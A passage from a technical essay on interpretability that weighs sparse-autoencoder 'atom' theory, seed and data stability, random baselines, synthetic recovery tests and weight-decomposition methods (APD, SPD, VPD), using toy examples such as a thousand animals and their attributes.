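We could also ask whether the attributes qualify as atoms. If there are only a thousand animals, each with fixed proportions of the fifty attributes, the attribute values lie on a thousand lines. Because these lines are a finite number of smaller subspaces, the values aren't rich. If individual animals varied freely in every attribute, the values would be rich, and one entry per animal would no longer be exact. But many other sets of fifty directions would then describe the same fifty-dimensional space exactly, and nothing in the theorem would make "size" a more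 correct entry than a mixture of size and furriness. Peng and colleagues avoid this case by studying dictionaries with more entries than dimensions.

Compromises between the two dictionaries can be expensive. According to another theorem in the paper, for almost every choice of atomic directions in d dimensions, an exact dictionary with a width M′ larger than d needs at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

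entries on some input. For a thousand randomly chosen animal directions in fifty dimensions, cutting the width to 900 would raise the number of entries needed from one to at least six. Cutting it to 500 would raise it to at least 26. Animals built from shared attributes aren't random, though, so cheaper compromises may exist for them.

Bushnaq's circuits read both kinds of direction, so the dictionary that would suit them has all 1,050 entries. To give an elephant and its fifty attributes their own coefficients, it has to use 51 entries at once, and the isometry condition must then hold for combinations of up to 102. It fails for this one:

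elephant − g₁u₁ − g₂u₂ − … − g₅₀u₅₀ = 0

The g's are the elephant's attribute values and the u's are the corresponding directions. Subtracting these attributes from the elephant vector leaves zero, even though the coefficient on "elephant" is 1. The joint dictionary is therefore not one of the theorem's candidates, whatever the circuits do.

Chanind's preferred dictionary, which contains the attributes plus a separate label for each animal, has a similar problem if every animal has all fifty attributes. Each animal then uses 51 entries at once, and any 102 directions in a hundred dimensions are linearly dependent. If each animal had only a handful of attributes, this dictionary could meet the condition, and the atomic theory would then be close to a formal version of chanind's view.

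The theorem identifies an efficient description of the activations. Its assumptions don't involve the later layers, so it doesn't identify the variables that circuits use. In the one-animal case, the atoms are the animals even if most of the network's circuits use "size".

### Why a small dictionary might still find atoms

Nobody knows M for a real model, and it may be far larger than any dictionary researchers can train. Peng and colleagues therefore prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary that is too small still finds the most common atoms, and a larger one finds more of them. They call this the recovery principle.

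Their example is a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save a word and shorten the daily description. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". This vocabulary has as many words as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and its description of a lone tree is longer. So there is some pressure to adopt the atoms, "tree" and "sidewalk", even when words are scarce.

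The strength of that pressure depends on how one measures length. "Sidewalktree" saves a word when the tree and sidewalk appear together and adds a word when the tree is alone, so it gives shorter descriptions on average if lone trees are the rarer case. (It can't describe a sidewalk without a tree.) Peng and colleagues measure length by the largest number of entries that any input needs, so the shorter average makes no difference under their measure. It does lower an L1 penalty, so the common combinations in Till's argument could still be favored over the atoms in an autoencoder that uses one.

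In the formal version, a dictionary of width m recovers an atom that is active on a fraction p of inputs if

p ≥ C·T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all atoms after the m most common ones, and C doesn't depend on m or M. The proof assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, that the dictionary's L0 limit equals the true K, and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls in proportion to 1/i², the number of atoms covered grows only with the square root of m, so quadrupling the width doubles it. Autoencoders in the paper's simulations recovered a much larger share.

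A further theorem deals with atoms that never occur without a more general one, as "corgi" never occurs without "dog". Here a dictionary can recover the inputs on which each atom is active, but its directions and coefficients aren't unique. Let p and c be the directions of the parent and child, and let their values be s and t. For any λ of zero or more,

sp + tc = (s + λt)p + t(c − λp)

Both sides have two terms that are active on the same inputs, but the parent's coefficient is larger on the right. If every elephant in the data is grey, a dictionary could correctly mark "grey" as active but give it a coefficient that no circuit uses.

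### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into a single vector so that programs can compare texts by their vectors. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million of these vectors. The autoencoders ranged in width from 512 to 131,072, and k rose from 32 to 128 as the width increased.

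If larger dictionaries find more atoms without losing the common ones, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one and counted a match when the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. They also retrained some of the Gemini autoencoders from a different random seed, which changes the starting point of training, as a control:

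| Width | Gemini latents matched in every larger dictionary | Nemotron latents matched in every larger dictionary | Gemini latents matched after a change of seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The number of persistent Gemini latents rises from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, although the percentage doesn't rise steadily. As the theory predicts, persistent latents also tended to be more common than the others. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80–92% of the time.

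A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far too high to arise by chance in thousands of dimensions, but it is a loose standard for identifying the units. If the "red" and "square" directions are perpendicular, a "red square" direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A "red" latent in a small dictionary would therefore count as persistent even if the larger dictionary had only "red square".

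Matching latents by when they are active is a better test for this purpose. Suppose red inputs are rare, and "red square" is active on a fraction q of them, always with the same strength. Its correlation with "red" is then about √q, so red squares would have to make up about half of all red inputs for the correlation to pass a threshold of 0.7. By this measure, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents at width 4,096 were still persistent. This is good evidence that many latents aren't simply splitting into ever narrower ones as dictionaries grow.

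Peng and colleagues tested how much dictionaries depend on their training data by comparing dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five mixtures of texts, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs. With principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% matched, and typically about 1%. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because principal components are known to depend heavily on the data. The two models' own dictionaries also had units in common. At width 131,072, about 11,000 latents in one (roughly 8%) were active on much the same texts as a latent in the other.

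These results concern embeddings, which are the final output of their models. No later layer takes them as input, so the tests can't show whether the atoms are the variables that circuits use. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the internal activations of language models.

### The parent feature that disappears and returns

The theory also predicts that a sufficiently wide dictionary contains both general and specific atoms. Peng and colleagues tested this with three sets of nested categories: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they chose the latent that best identified its members in half of the data and tested it on the other half. On average, accuracy at every level of each hierarchy was highest at a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072.

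Some parents disappeared at intermediate widths and came back. Here is the share of words with various beginnings on which Gemini's best latent for "starts with A" was active:

| Width | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues attribute this U-shape to "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. For example, a "pet" atom might have two children, "dog" and "cat". If the whole family gets one latent, the best one is mostly "pet" and is active for both animals. If it gets two, the best pair is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent. In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" did each contain some of the direction for "a".

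However, k also rose with width in these dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues raised k in the smaller ones to 128, the value used in the largest, the U-shape disappeared. The parent's return is therefore poor evidence that extra width repairs splitting. The result fits better with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that autoencoders mix features when their L0 is too low. Peng and colleagues similarly suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents.

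No dictionary of any width reliably identified a city's continent from the city's name alone, so the researchers instead embedded the question "what continent is [city] in". If an attribute is strongly present only when the text includes a question about it, the set of active atoms depends on the task as well as the city.

### Different seeds, different latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, 2025) presents the most direct objection to a single set of units. If the latents change when only the random seed changes, they can't all be the model's own units.

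The seed control in the table above partly supports them. At a width of 512, nearly all of Gemini's latents reappeared when the seed changed, but at 32,768 nearly half did not. The dictionaries trained on different texts had 16,384 latents, so some of the differences between them would probably have appeared even if the texts had been identical.

The two findings are compatible because a dictionary can have a stable core and an unstable remainder. Under the atomic theory, the unstable latents stand for atoms too rare for a dictionary of that width to recover reliably. They might instead come from parts of the data that several sets of latents describe about equally well, as in the over-splitting that Makelov and colleagues found. If the first explanation is right, latents that are unstable at a width of 32,768 should become stable in much wider dictionaries. Peng and colleagues didn't repeat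 the seed control at 131,072, which would have helped test this.

### How well do random directions do?

Korznikov and colleagues, whose random baselines did surprisingly well at editing attributes, raise a different doubt. They ran the same comparison on other common measures of a dictionary's quality. These are results for the batch version of TopK on Gemma-2-2B, where the restricted autoencoders had to keep each direction close to a random starting point:

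| Minimum cosine similarity with the random start | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent at predicting a concept | Attribute editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The 0.8 limit allows a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with a real feature, but the 0.95 limit allows only about 0.31, so this similarity is less likely to explain the editing score of 0.68. A language model's descriptions of the latents were also nearly as accurate with the 0.8 limit (0.88) as without it (0.90).

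Training does help, though. In 30 comparisons across two models, with three runs each, ordinary autoencoders explained significantly more variance every time. They were significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20. Some of the ties in editing are uninformative because even the ordinary autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, and an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

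Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. It doesn't contradict the atomic theory, because the best evidence for that theory is agreement between separately trained dictionaries, and two sets of unrelated random directions would almost never match at 0.7. The criticism applies more to the tests with nested categories, because a wide dictionary has so many latents that some may fit a category by luck. Dictionaries with random directions would be a good control for those tests.

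The two papers seem to conflict over how far directions move in training. Korznikov and colleagues report that after 10% of training, many directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting points. If that held until the end of training, latents from two runs that both moved towards the same feature would typically have a cosine similarity of at most 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Peng and colleagues found matches of 0.7 or more for 87% of latents at a width of 4,096. Their latents must have moved much further, perhaps because the autoencoders trained for longer or because embeddings are easier data.

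### Data with known atoms

Dictionaries could agree because they share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove they are right. Synthetic data provide a stricter test because researchers choose the atoms. Korznikov and colleagues made activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct width and L0.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none. The batch version of TopK, for instance, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. With a more realistic range of frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, although each explained about 71% of the variance.

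The features the autoencoders recovered were almost all among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues regard this as a failure, but the recovery principle also predicts this pattern. The results conflict with the theory in how much the autoencoders recovered. When a dictionary is as wide as the number of atoms, T(m) is zero, so a dictionary with close to the lowest possible error should recover every atom. The trained dictionaries evidently didn't get close to that error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it undermines the assumption that ordinary training satisfies its conditions.

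Active features are also unusually hard to identify in these data. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add interference of about 0.45 to the projection onto any feature's direction. Of the roughly 3,180 absent features, about 40 will have a projection above 1, which is the typical value for an active feature. An encoder that relies on projections will often pick the wrong latents, even with a perfect dictionary. Interference can't be the whole explanation, though, because TopK found the directions anyway.

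Peng and colleagues used TopK, so its success on synthetic data matters for their results. Korznikov and colleagues think that success is an artefact of the synthetic data, because on real activations the random baselines came close to TopK as well. But they based this comparison on the same scores that they say can't show whether a dictionary has found real features.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a more complete failure. The data had 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on average. In some versions, many features could occur only together with a parent. The experiment followed a protocol set out in advance as an open problem. It was meant to find when an autoencoder recovers these features and when it merges a parent with its child. Recovery required a separate latent for every feature,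 each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its feature.

In 200 training runs across ten settings, no autoencoder recovered the features or merged any pair of them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 runs, which used a more common training method and covered all 165 settings in the protocol, also produced no recoveries or merges. A third of those runs had only 128 latents, so they couldn't have recovered all 256 features. Even in the best setting, only 4.6% of features had a matching latent.

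By the calculation above, this dataset is easier to read than the previous one. With no parent or child features, fewer than one absent feature per input would have a read-off above the average strength of an active feature. The dictionaries probably failed instead because they weren't sparse. They used 10 to 28 times the true proportion of entries. In every setting of the main experiment, at least 75 latents were active for a 64-dimensional activation, counting even tiny coefficients. With so many active at once, many sets of directions can rebuild the activation, so the fit is weak evidence of which directions are right.

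This is why the diffuse phase doesn't refute the atomic theory, which concerns dictionaries that use no more than K entries. Plascencia tested only plain autoencoders with an L1 penalty, on one random draw of the 256 directions, and notes that TopK and other newer designs might do better. But the results do contradict the idea that low error and a sparsity penalty are enough to find the correct units. They also limit what one can infer from theorems about the best possible dictionary. The research agenda behind the protocol includes a proof that when one feature never occurs without another, the best dictionary merges the two. None of the trained dictionaries merged features this way, even when every feature belonged to such a pair.

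### Knowledge that isn't a feature

All of these studies look for the right list of features. In the LessWrong essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith doubts that such a list would be a complete account of a network. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions. But he thinks the success of sparse autoencoders has made people too ready to assume the strong hypothesis, which is that everything a network represents consists of such features.

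He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A programmer says of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This describes the program's play accurately and helps to predict its moves, but no part of the program stores that rule, so listing every variable would not reveal it. This tendency results from many other rules working together.

Smith's argument doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, which covers only activations that are sparse sums of atoms. The matches between dictionaries don't refute it either, because a network can have stable, common features and still have knowledge in Dennett's indirect sense. For example, a circuit that reads "elephant" might make "crushed" a more likely word and "lifted" a less likely one, even if the network had no "heavy" direction. The network would behave as if it knew that elephants are heavy, but a complete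 and correct list of its atoms would include "elephant" and not "heavy".

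## Can the units be found from the model's computation instead?

The network that reads colour and shape separately was proposed to illustrate the difference between features of the activations and features of the model. Features of the activations capture statistical patterns at one layer, for instance by describing its activations in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the ones that its computations use. The same work suggests looking for the features that make the causal graph of the whole model simplest, with few edges and separate modules for circuits that do different things.

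An ordinary sparse autoencoder is used to find features of the activations. These may also be features of the model, but the activations at one layer don't show whether later layers use colours and shapes separately or in combination.

Activations can also contain patterns that no later layer uses. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², each computing ReLU(px + q) with its own p and q, and the next layer takes one weighted sum of their outputs. That sum depends on a single direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and the next layer doesn't use the nine perpendicular directions. As x varies, the activations trace a curve, and an autoencoder would fit its latents to stretches of that curve. The direction that gives x² can be found from the next layer's weights, but not from the curve alone.

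The unused directions are obvious here because the next layer uses only one direction. They would be much harder to spot if 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons. Latents along unused directions might look meaningful, since they would respond to inputs for particular functions.

A commenter pointed out that someone could notice from the activations alone that the coloured shapes factor into colours and shapes. One of the researchers replied that finding this pattern doesn't show that the model uses it, but agreed that the argument didn't prove that the usual approach must fail. We don't know how often a sensible guess from one layer's activations would be wrong. Training adapts activations to the circuits that read them, so they may contain useful clues.

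### Dictionaries that use more of the network

An end-to-end autoencoder has the usual encoder and decoder, but its reconstruction replaces the activation in the running network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as a search for directions that reproduce the network's output, and sometimes its later activations, with as few active latents as possible. This adds information about which reconstruction errors matter. In the x² example, errors along the nine unused directions don't change the output, so the autoencoder can ignore them.

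It wouldn't separate "red" from "red square", though. The composed and factored dictionaries both rebuild the activation exactly, so the later layers produce the same output from either. The sparsity penalty then favours the composed one, as it does for an ordinary autoencoder.

A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input through sparse latents, which adds information about what the layer computes. Suppose the layer writes one vector for an object's colour and another for its shape. A single "red square" latent can write both, so merging the two still reduces the number of active latents. If the layer uses only colour, merging no longer helps, because a "red" latent is enough. But a wide transcoder could still split "red" into "red square" and "red circle" without raising its L0. Braun and colleagues make a similar point about a linear layer, where a transcoder could keep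 adding narrower latents to become sparser.

A crosscoder reads and reconstructs activations from several layers at once, so it can use one latent for something that persists across layers, but this doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one layer contains both colour and shape and the next contains only colour. A single "red square" latent could write "red" plus "square" at the first layer and only "red" at the second, keeping L0 at 1.

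Dictionaries trained on attributions use estimates, often computed from gradients, of how much each part of an activation affects a later result. The gradient of an output is the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase that output fastest. If one output depends only on redness and another only on squareness, their gradients point along "red" and "square". A dictionary that represents each gradient separately needs only one latent for each, so sparsity no longer favours a latent for the pair. However, if training uses a single output that depends on both, such as the total prediction error, the gradient combines them again. Gradients can also be nearly zero where a larger change would matter, for instance when an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one word.

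The researchers also suggested decomposing several layers together and penalising connections between their features. This helps only if the penalty counts all connections in the network. Suppose later layers have separate detectors for red, blue, square and circle. The factored dictionary needs four connections to them and the composed dictionary needs eight. But on a single red square, each dictionary has two active connections, so a penalty on only active connections would favour neither.

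All these methods use more information than an ordinary autoencoder, but that doesn't guarantee that they find the right units. The researchers doubted that the plain version of any public method, including transcoders and crosscoders, would handle all their examples.

### How weights can read both "elephant" and "size"

Bushnaq ended his note on the thousand animals by suggesting that researchers decompose the network's weights into simple circuits and then see which directions those circuits read from and write to. He expected this to reveal both the animals and the attributes.

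A weight matrix W turns an activation a into Wa, and it can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices. Each rank-one matrix uvᵀ has one reading direction v and one writing direction u:

(uvᵀ)a = (v·a)u

The number v·a is the read-off along v. The bunny example shows why this helps. Suppose the next layer has three neurons that read "bunny", "cute" and "furry", and let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the unit vectors for those neurons. Then

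W = n₁bunnyᵀ + n₂cuteᵀ + n₃furryᵀ

For an ordinary bunny, whose activation is (0.8, 0.6), the three pieces write 1, 0.8 and 0.6, which are exactly the values the circuits use. The pieces have to add up to the weight matrix, and they do. Their reading directions, multiplied by the read-offs, don't have to add up to the activation, so the doubling that was a problem for the dictionary isn't a problem here.

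But the same matrix also equals a sum of two pieces that read only attributes:

W = (n₂ + 0.8n₁)cuteᵀ + (n₃ + 0.6n₁)furryᵀ

The requirement that the pieces add up to W therefore doesn't determine them. Weight-decomposition methods choose between possible decompositions according to which pieces the network needs on each input. Suppose that only a fact about elephants and the elephant's size affect the output on some elephant input. A decomposition with pieces for both animals and attributes needs the piece that reads "elephant" and the one that reads "size". The pieces for absent animals can be left out if thresholds in the layer already remove their small read-offs. A decomposition into attributes alone needs all fifty pieces, because each supplies part of the "elephant" read-off.

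If the output depended on the fact and on all fifty attributes separately, the comparison would be 51 pieces against 50, which slightly favours the attributes. So the method should find both kinds of unit only if the network usually needs few of these circuits at once.

### The first method and its toy models

Braun and colleagues developed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on that add up to it. Because each component is as long as θ, it can represent a computation spread over several layers. Training balances three requirements:

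- Faithfulness: the components should sum to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + …
- Minimality: each input should need few components. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to the output, keeps the highest-scoring ones and runs the network again with only their sum as its weights. The loss measures how much the output changes.
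- Simplicity: each active component should involve few layers and few independent pairs of reading and writing directions. The loss adds up the strengths of these pairs, each raised to a power between 0 and 1.

Without the simplicity term, a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the other two.

Braun and colleagues think this gives a better definition of a feature, as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination. They also suggest that the "Einstein" latent points partly towards physics because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to activations in that direction. If so, "physics" would be a unit of the computation even when a sparse dictionary needs only "Einstein". They didn't test this explanation on a language model.

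"Interpretability in Parameter Space" tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms were thought to be known. In Elhage and colleagues' network for compressing and recovering features, each column of the weight matrix matters only when its feature is present. APD recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly, but its components were 6% to 11% too short.

Another network had 50 neurons and approximated x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs, spreading each calculation over several neurons. APD found a component for each input. Removing half the components usually had little effect if the relevant ones stayed, and a large effect if they didn't. Some components also did part of the calculation for another input, more often when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

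APD is impractical for large models because each component can take as much memory as the original network. A thousand animal components could need a thousand times the network's memory. The results were also sensitive to training settings, especially the number of components kept for each input.

### Testing combinations of missing pieces

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces computation by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. There can be more of these than the matrix has rows or columns. The method, SPD, also replaces gradient estimates with a test of whether the network can do without each piece.

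For every input, small auxiliary networks predict each piece's causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1. SPD multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training penalises changes to the network's output, high values of g, and any difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.

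Testing partial combinations prevents a kind of cheating that matters for the elephant problem. Suppose a decomposition has no piece that reads "size", and each of the thousand animal pieces also writes its own animal's size to the size circuit. The circuit receives the right value when only the "elephant" piece is on, but twenty times that value when all thousand are on, for the same reason that summing the raw animal read-offs made the activation twenty times too long.

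To match the original weights, the decomposition would need another piece that subtracts nineteen times the right value. It could mark that piece as unimportant on every input, which would work if the test always removed all the unimportant pieces together. But SPD leaves some of these pieces partly on, so the size circuit receives the wrong value and the loss rises.

On Elhage and colleagues' network, SPD recovered the lengths of the columns more accurately than APD:

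| Features and dimensions | APD: similarity of direction | APD: relative length | SPD: similarity of direction | SPD: relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 2 | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 in 10 | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A variant of this network is more relevant to the dispute about base units. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the compression and recovery steps. With five features in two dimensions, SPD found five pieces in the matrix that writes the activations but only two in the identity matrix that reads them. In this small example, the number of units therefore depends on which part of the computation one examines. APD failed on this variant.

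It also shows that weight decomposition may be unable to separate parts that a network nearly always uses together. The network needs both pieces of the identity matrix on nearly every input, so any two independent directions in the plane would work equally well. Likewise, if a network always used all fifty animal attributes together, weight decomposition could find a fifty-dimensional block without finding "size" inside it. Isolating "size" requires inputs where the network uses size but doesn't need furriness.

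Even in toy networks, the right decomposition wasn't always obvious. In the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, APD split the output matrix into roughly one component per input. SPD instead found 50 pieces that were active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one large component. They now think APD's result was wrong because its limit on active components was poorly chosen. But SPD also split the output matrix into about one piece per input when its own penalty was too strong. In the networks spread over two or three layers, results also varied with the random seed.

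### Decomposing a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended parameter decomposition to a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, builds on SPD but also searches for the partial ablations of supposedly unimportant pieces that would change the output most. This makes it harder for a bad decomposition to pass because random tests missed its weaknesses.

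VPD also penalises pieces that the network needs on too many inputs. This discourages merging unrelated rank-one pieces, which can add up to another rank-one piece if they write in the same direction. For instance, a piece that reads "elephant" could merge with one that reads "inflation". If the two words never appeared together, the merged piece would not increase the penalty on any single input, but the network would need it on more inputs than either original piece.

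The decomposition covered 24 weight matrices, leaving out the ones that convert words to activations and activations to word predictions. It had room for 38,912 rank-one pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each position in the text. Keeping only the important pieces made the model noticeably worse:

| Pieces used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of original training |
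|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All learned pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial ablations | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The right-hand column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss. By this measure, 205 pieces per position leave out much of what the model learned.

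VPD avoided feature splitting better than transcoders did. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from half to four times its original size, the number of pieces used at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used almost all their latents whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. This is good evidence that extra capacity doesn't make VPD divide its units further, though a stable set of units could still be the wrong one.

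VPD also achieved a lower prediction loss than transcoders at the same sparsity when both used their standard training. Part of that advantage came from their different training objectives, since VPD trains on the model's final output and ordinary transcoders train on each layer's output. With matched objectives, VPD no longer did better in every case, but it generalized better to tests that differed from its training.

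The most serious failure was that ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces completely changed the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320.

However, complete robustness may be too much to ask. Suppose the pieces for 999 absent animals each randomly add either 0.14 or −0.14 to a shared output. Most of this interference cancels, leaving a total of around 4.4 in either direction. If an adversary removes only the negative contributions, the total becomes about 70. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that strict tests can reject reasonable decompositions in this way. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people would want to perform, but don't know exactly how much robustness is enough.

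They also acknowledge that their measures of simplicity are only proxies. The goal is to describe the network's whole computation as simply as possible, but the method counts the weights the network needs. The two may differ when the pieces interact through non-linear functions. Looking at the weights removes some of a dictionary's assumptions, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a simple piece.

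### Has anyone tested the animals?

Nobody seems to have tested weight decomposition on Bushnaq's thousand animals, or on a smaller network where some circuits read whole concepts and others read the attributes that make them up. The toy model with the identity matrix is similar in one respect, because different matrices use the same space differently, but it doesn't have separate circuits for reading named attributes and whole concepts.

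There are some suggestive examples in the language model. In one attention layer, VPD found a piece that responds to "it" and another that responds to a broader group of words that often come before "is", such as "it" and "there". Both interact with the same piece elsewhere in the layer. In another layer, some pieces respond to an opening angle bracket, others to opening brackets in general, and others to a wider range of delimiters. Several of these are active at the same bracket.

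So weight decomposition can find specific and general units that are active together, as Bushnaq expected. But the categories in these examples are nested, which makes them closer to "corgi" and "dog" than to "elephant" and "size". The descriptions also come mainly from the text that activates each piece, so they don't show whether the broad and narrow pieces read overlapping directions in the way the animal example requires.

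A direct test would use a small network that stores facts about many animals and answers questions about their attributes. Researchers would need to vary the questions so that the network sometimes used size without furriness, and sometimes used identity without either. They could check whether the decomposition found reading directions for both attributes and identity, and whether the results changed with the random seed.

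Naming those directions would still require looking at data. A commenter on the original argument about activations pointed out that we can't determine what a classifier distinguishes from its weights unless we know what its inputs represent. The same weights could be harmless on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. A decomposition could identify the direction that a circuit reads without showing that the direction means "size".

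### Using interventions to choose between units

Interventions can help to distinguish between a circuit that reads the whole "elephant" direction and one that checks the attributes separately.

Suppose an elephant has a value of 0.14 for both "grey" and "size". Increase its greyness by 0.14 and reduce its size by the same amount. The read-off for "elephant" changes by

0.14 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.14 = 0

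A circuit that reads the whole-concept direction still receives 1 and should retrieve the usual facts. A circuit that retrieves them only when every attribute is above some threshold may fail, because the size value is now 0. If the model still retrieves the facts but its answers about size change, this is evidence that the network uses the two directions separately.

This test can't distinguish reading "elephant" from adding up fifty attributes with the corresponding weights, because the two are the same calculation. Only the number of edges in the diagram differs. But it can rule out circuits that apply separate thresholds to the attributes.

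The angle-bracket example shows how the effects of removing parts of a model can favor one choice of unit over another. The model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after a particular mathematical expression. Removing one of two pieces in its later layers reduced this to 0.158, removing the other reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The model became more likely to predict other delimiters, such as a closing round bracket. These pieces therefore seem to help select the type of bracket, while other parts of the model represent the need to close one. This shift to other delimiters would be harder to explain with a single "closing angle bracket" unit.

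A change in behaviour isn't enough to identify the right direction, however, because moving along a nearby direction will usually change the behaviour too. If a circuit reads "red", moving the activation along "red square" changes the circuit's reading by 71% as much as moving it the same distance along "red", and making the edit 41% larger gives the full effect. The edit also changes "square", so researchers will notice the mistake only if they check for side effects.

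Small errors are harder to detect. Moving along a direction 10 degrees away from the one that a linear circuit reads still produces 98.5% of the effect. Testing changes that should have no effect is more informative. Moving at right angles to the proposed direction shouldn't change what the circuit reads if that direction is right, but if it is 10 degrees off, one of those perpendicular moves will produce about 17% of the full effect. However, a high-dimensional activation space has hundreds or thousands of perpendicular directions to check.

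Bushnaq and colleagues' edit of the language model has the same limit. They found a piece that responded to the beginnings of emoticons and changed its writing direction so that the model would predict a surprised face. The edit worked, but so did a standard fine-tuning method that learned a small change to the same matrix from examples. With 947 examples, fine-tuning made the change with fewer side effects than the edit. They took those examples from places where the piece was important, but fine-tuning could learn its own reading and writing directions, so a successful edit doesn't show that the piece's directions are the right ones. They also chose this behaviour because only a few pieces seemed responsible for it.

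An intervention that leaves the output unchanged can also mislead, because networks sometimes compensate for the loss of a part they normally use. Large edits can push an activation far outside its usual range, where other circuits respond differently. The most useful experiment for the elephant would therefore change the size and the "elephant" read-off one at a time, by small amounts, while holding the other fixed.
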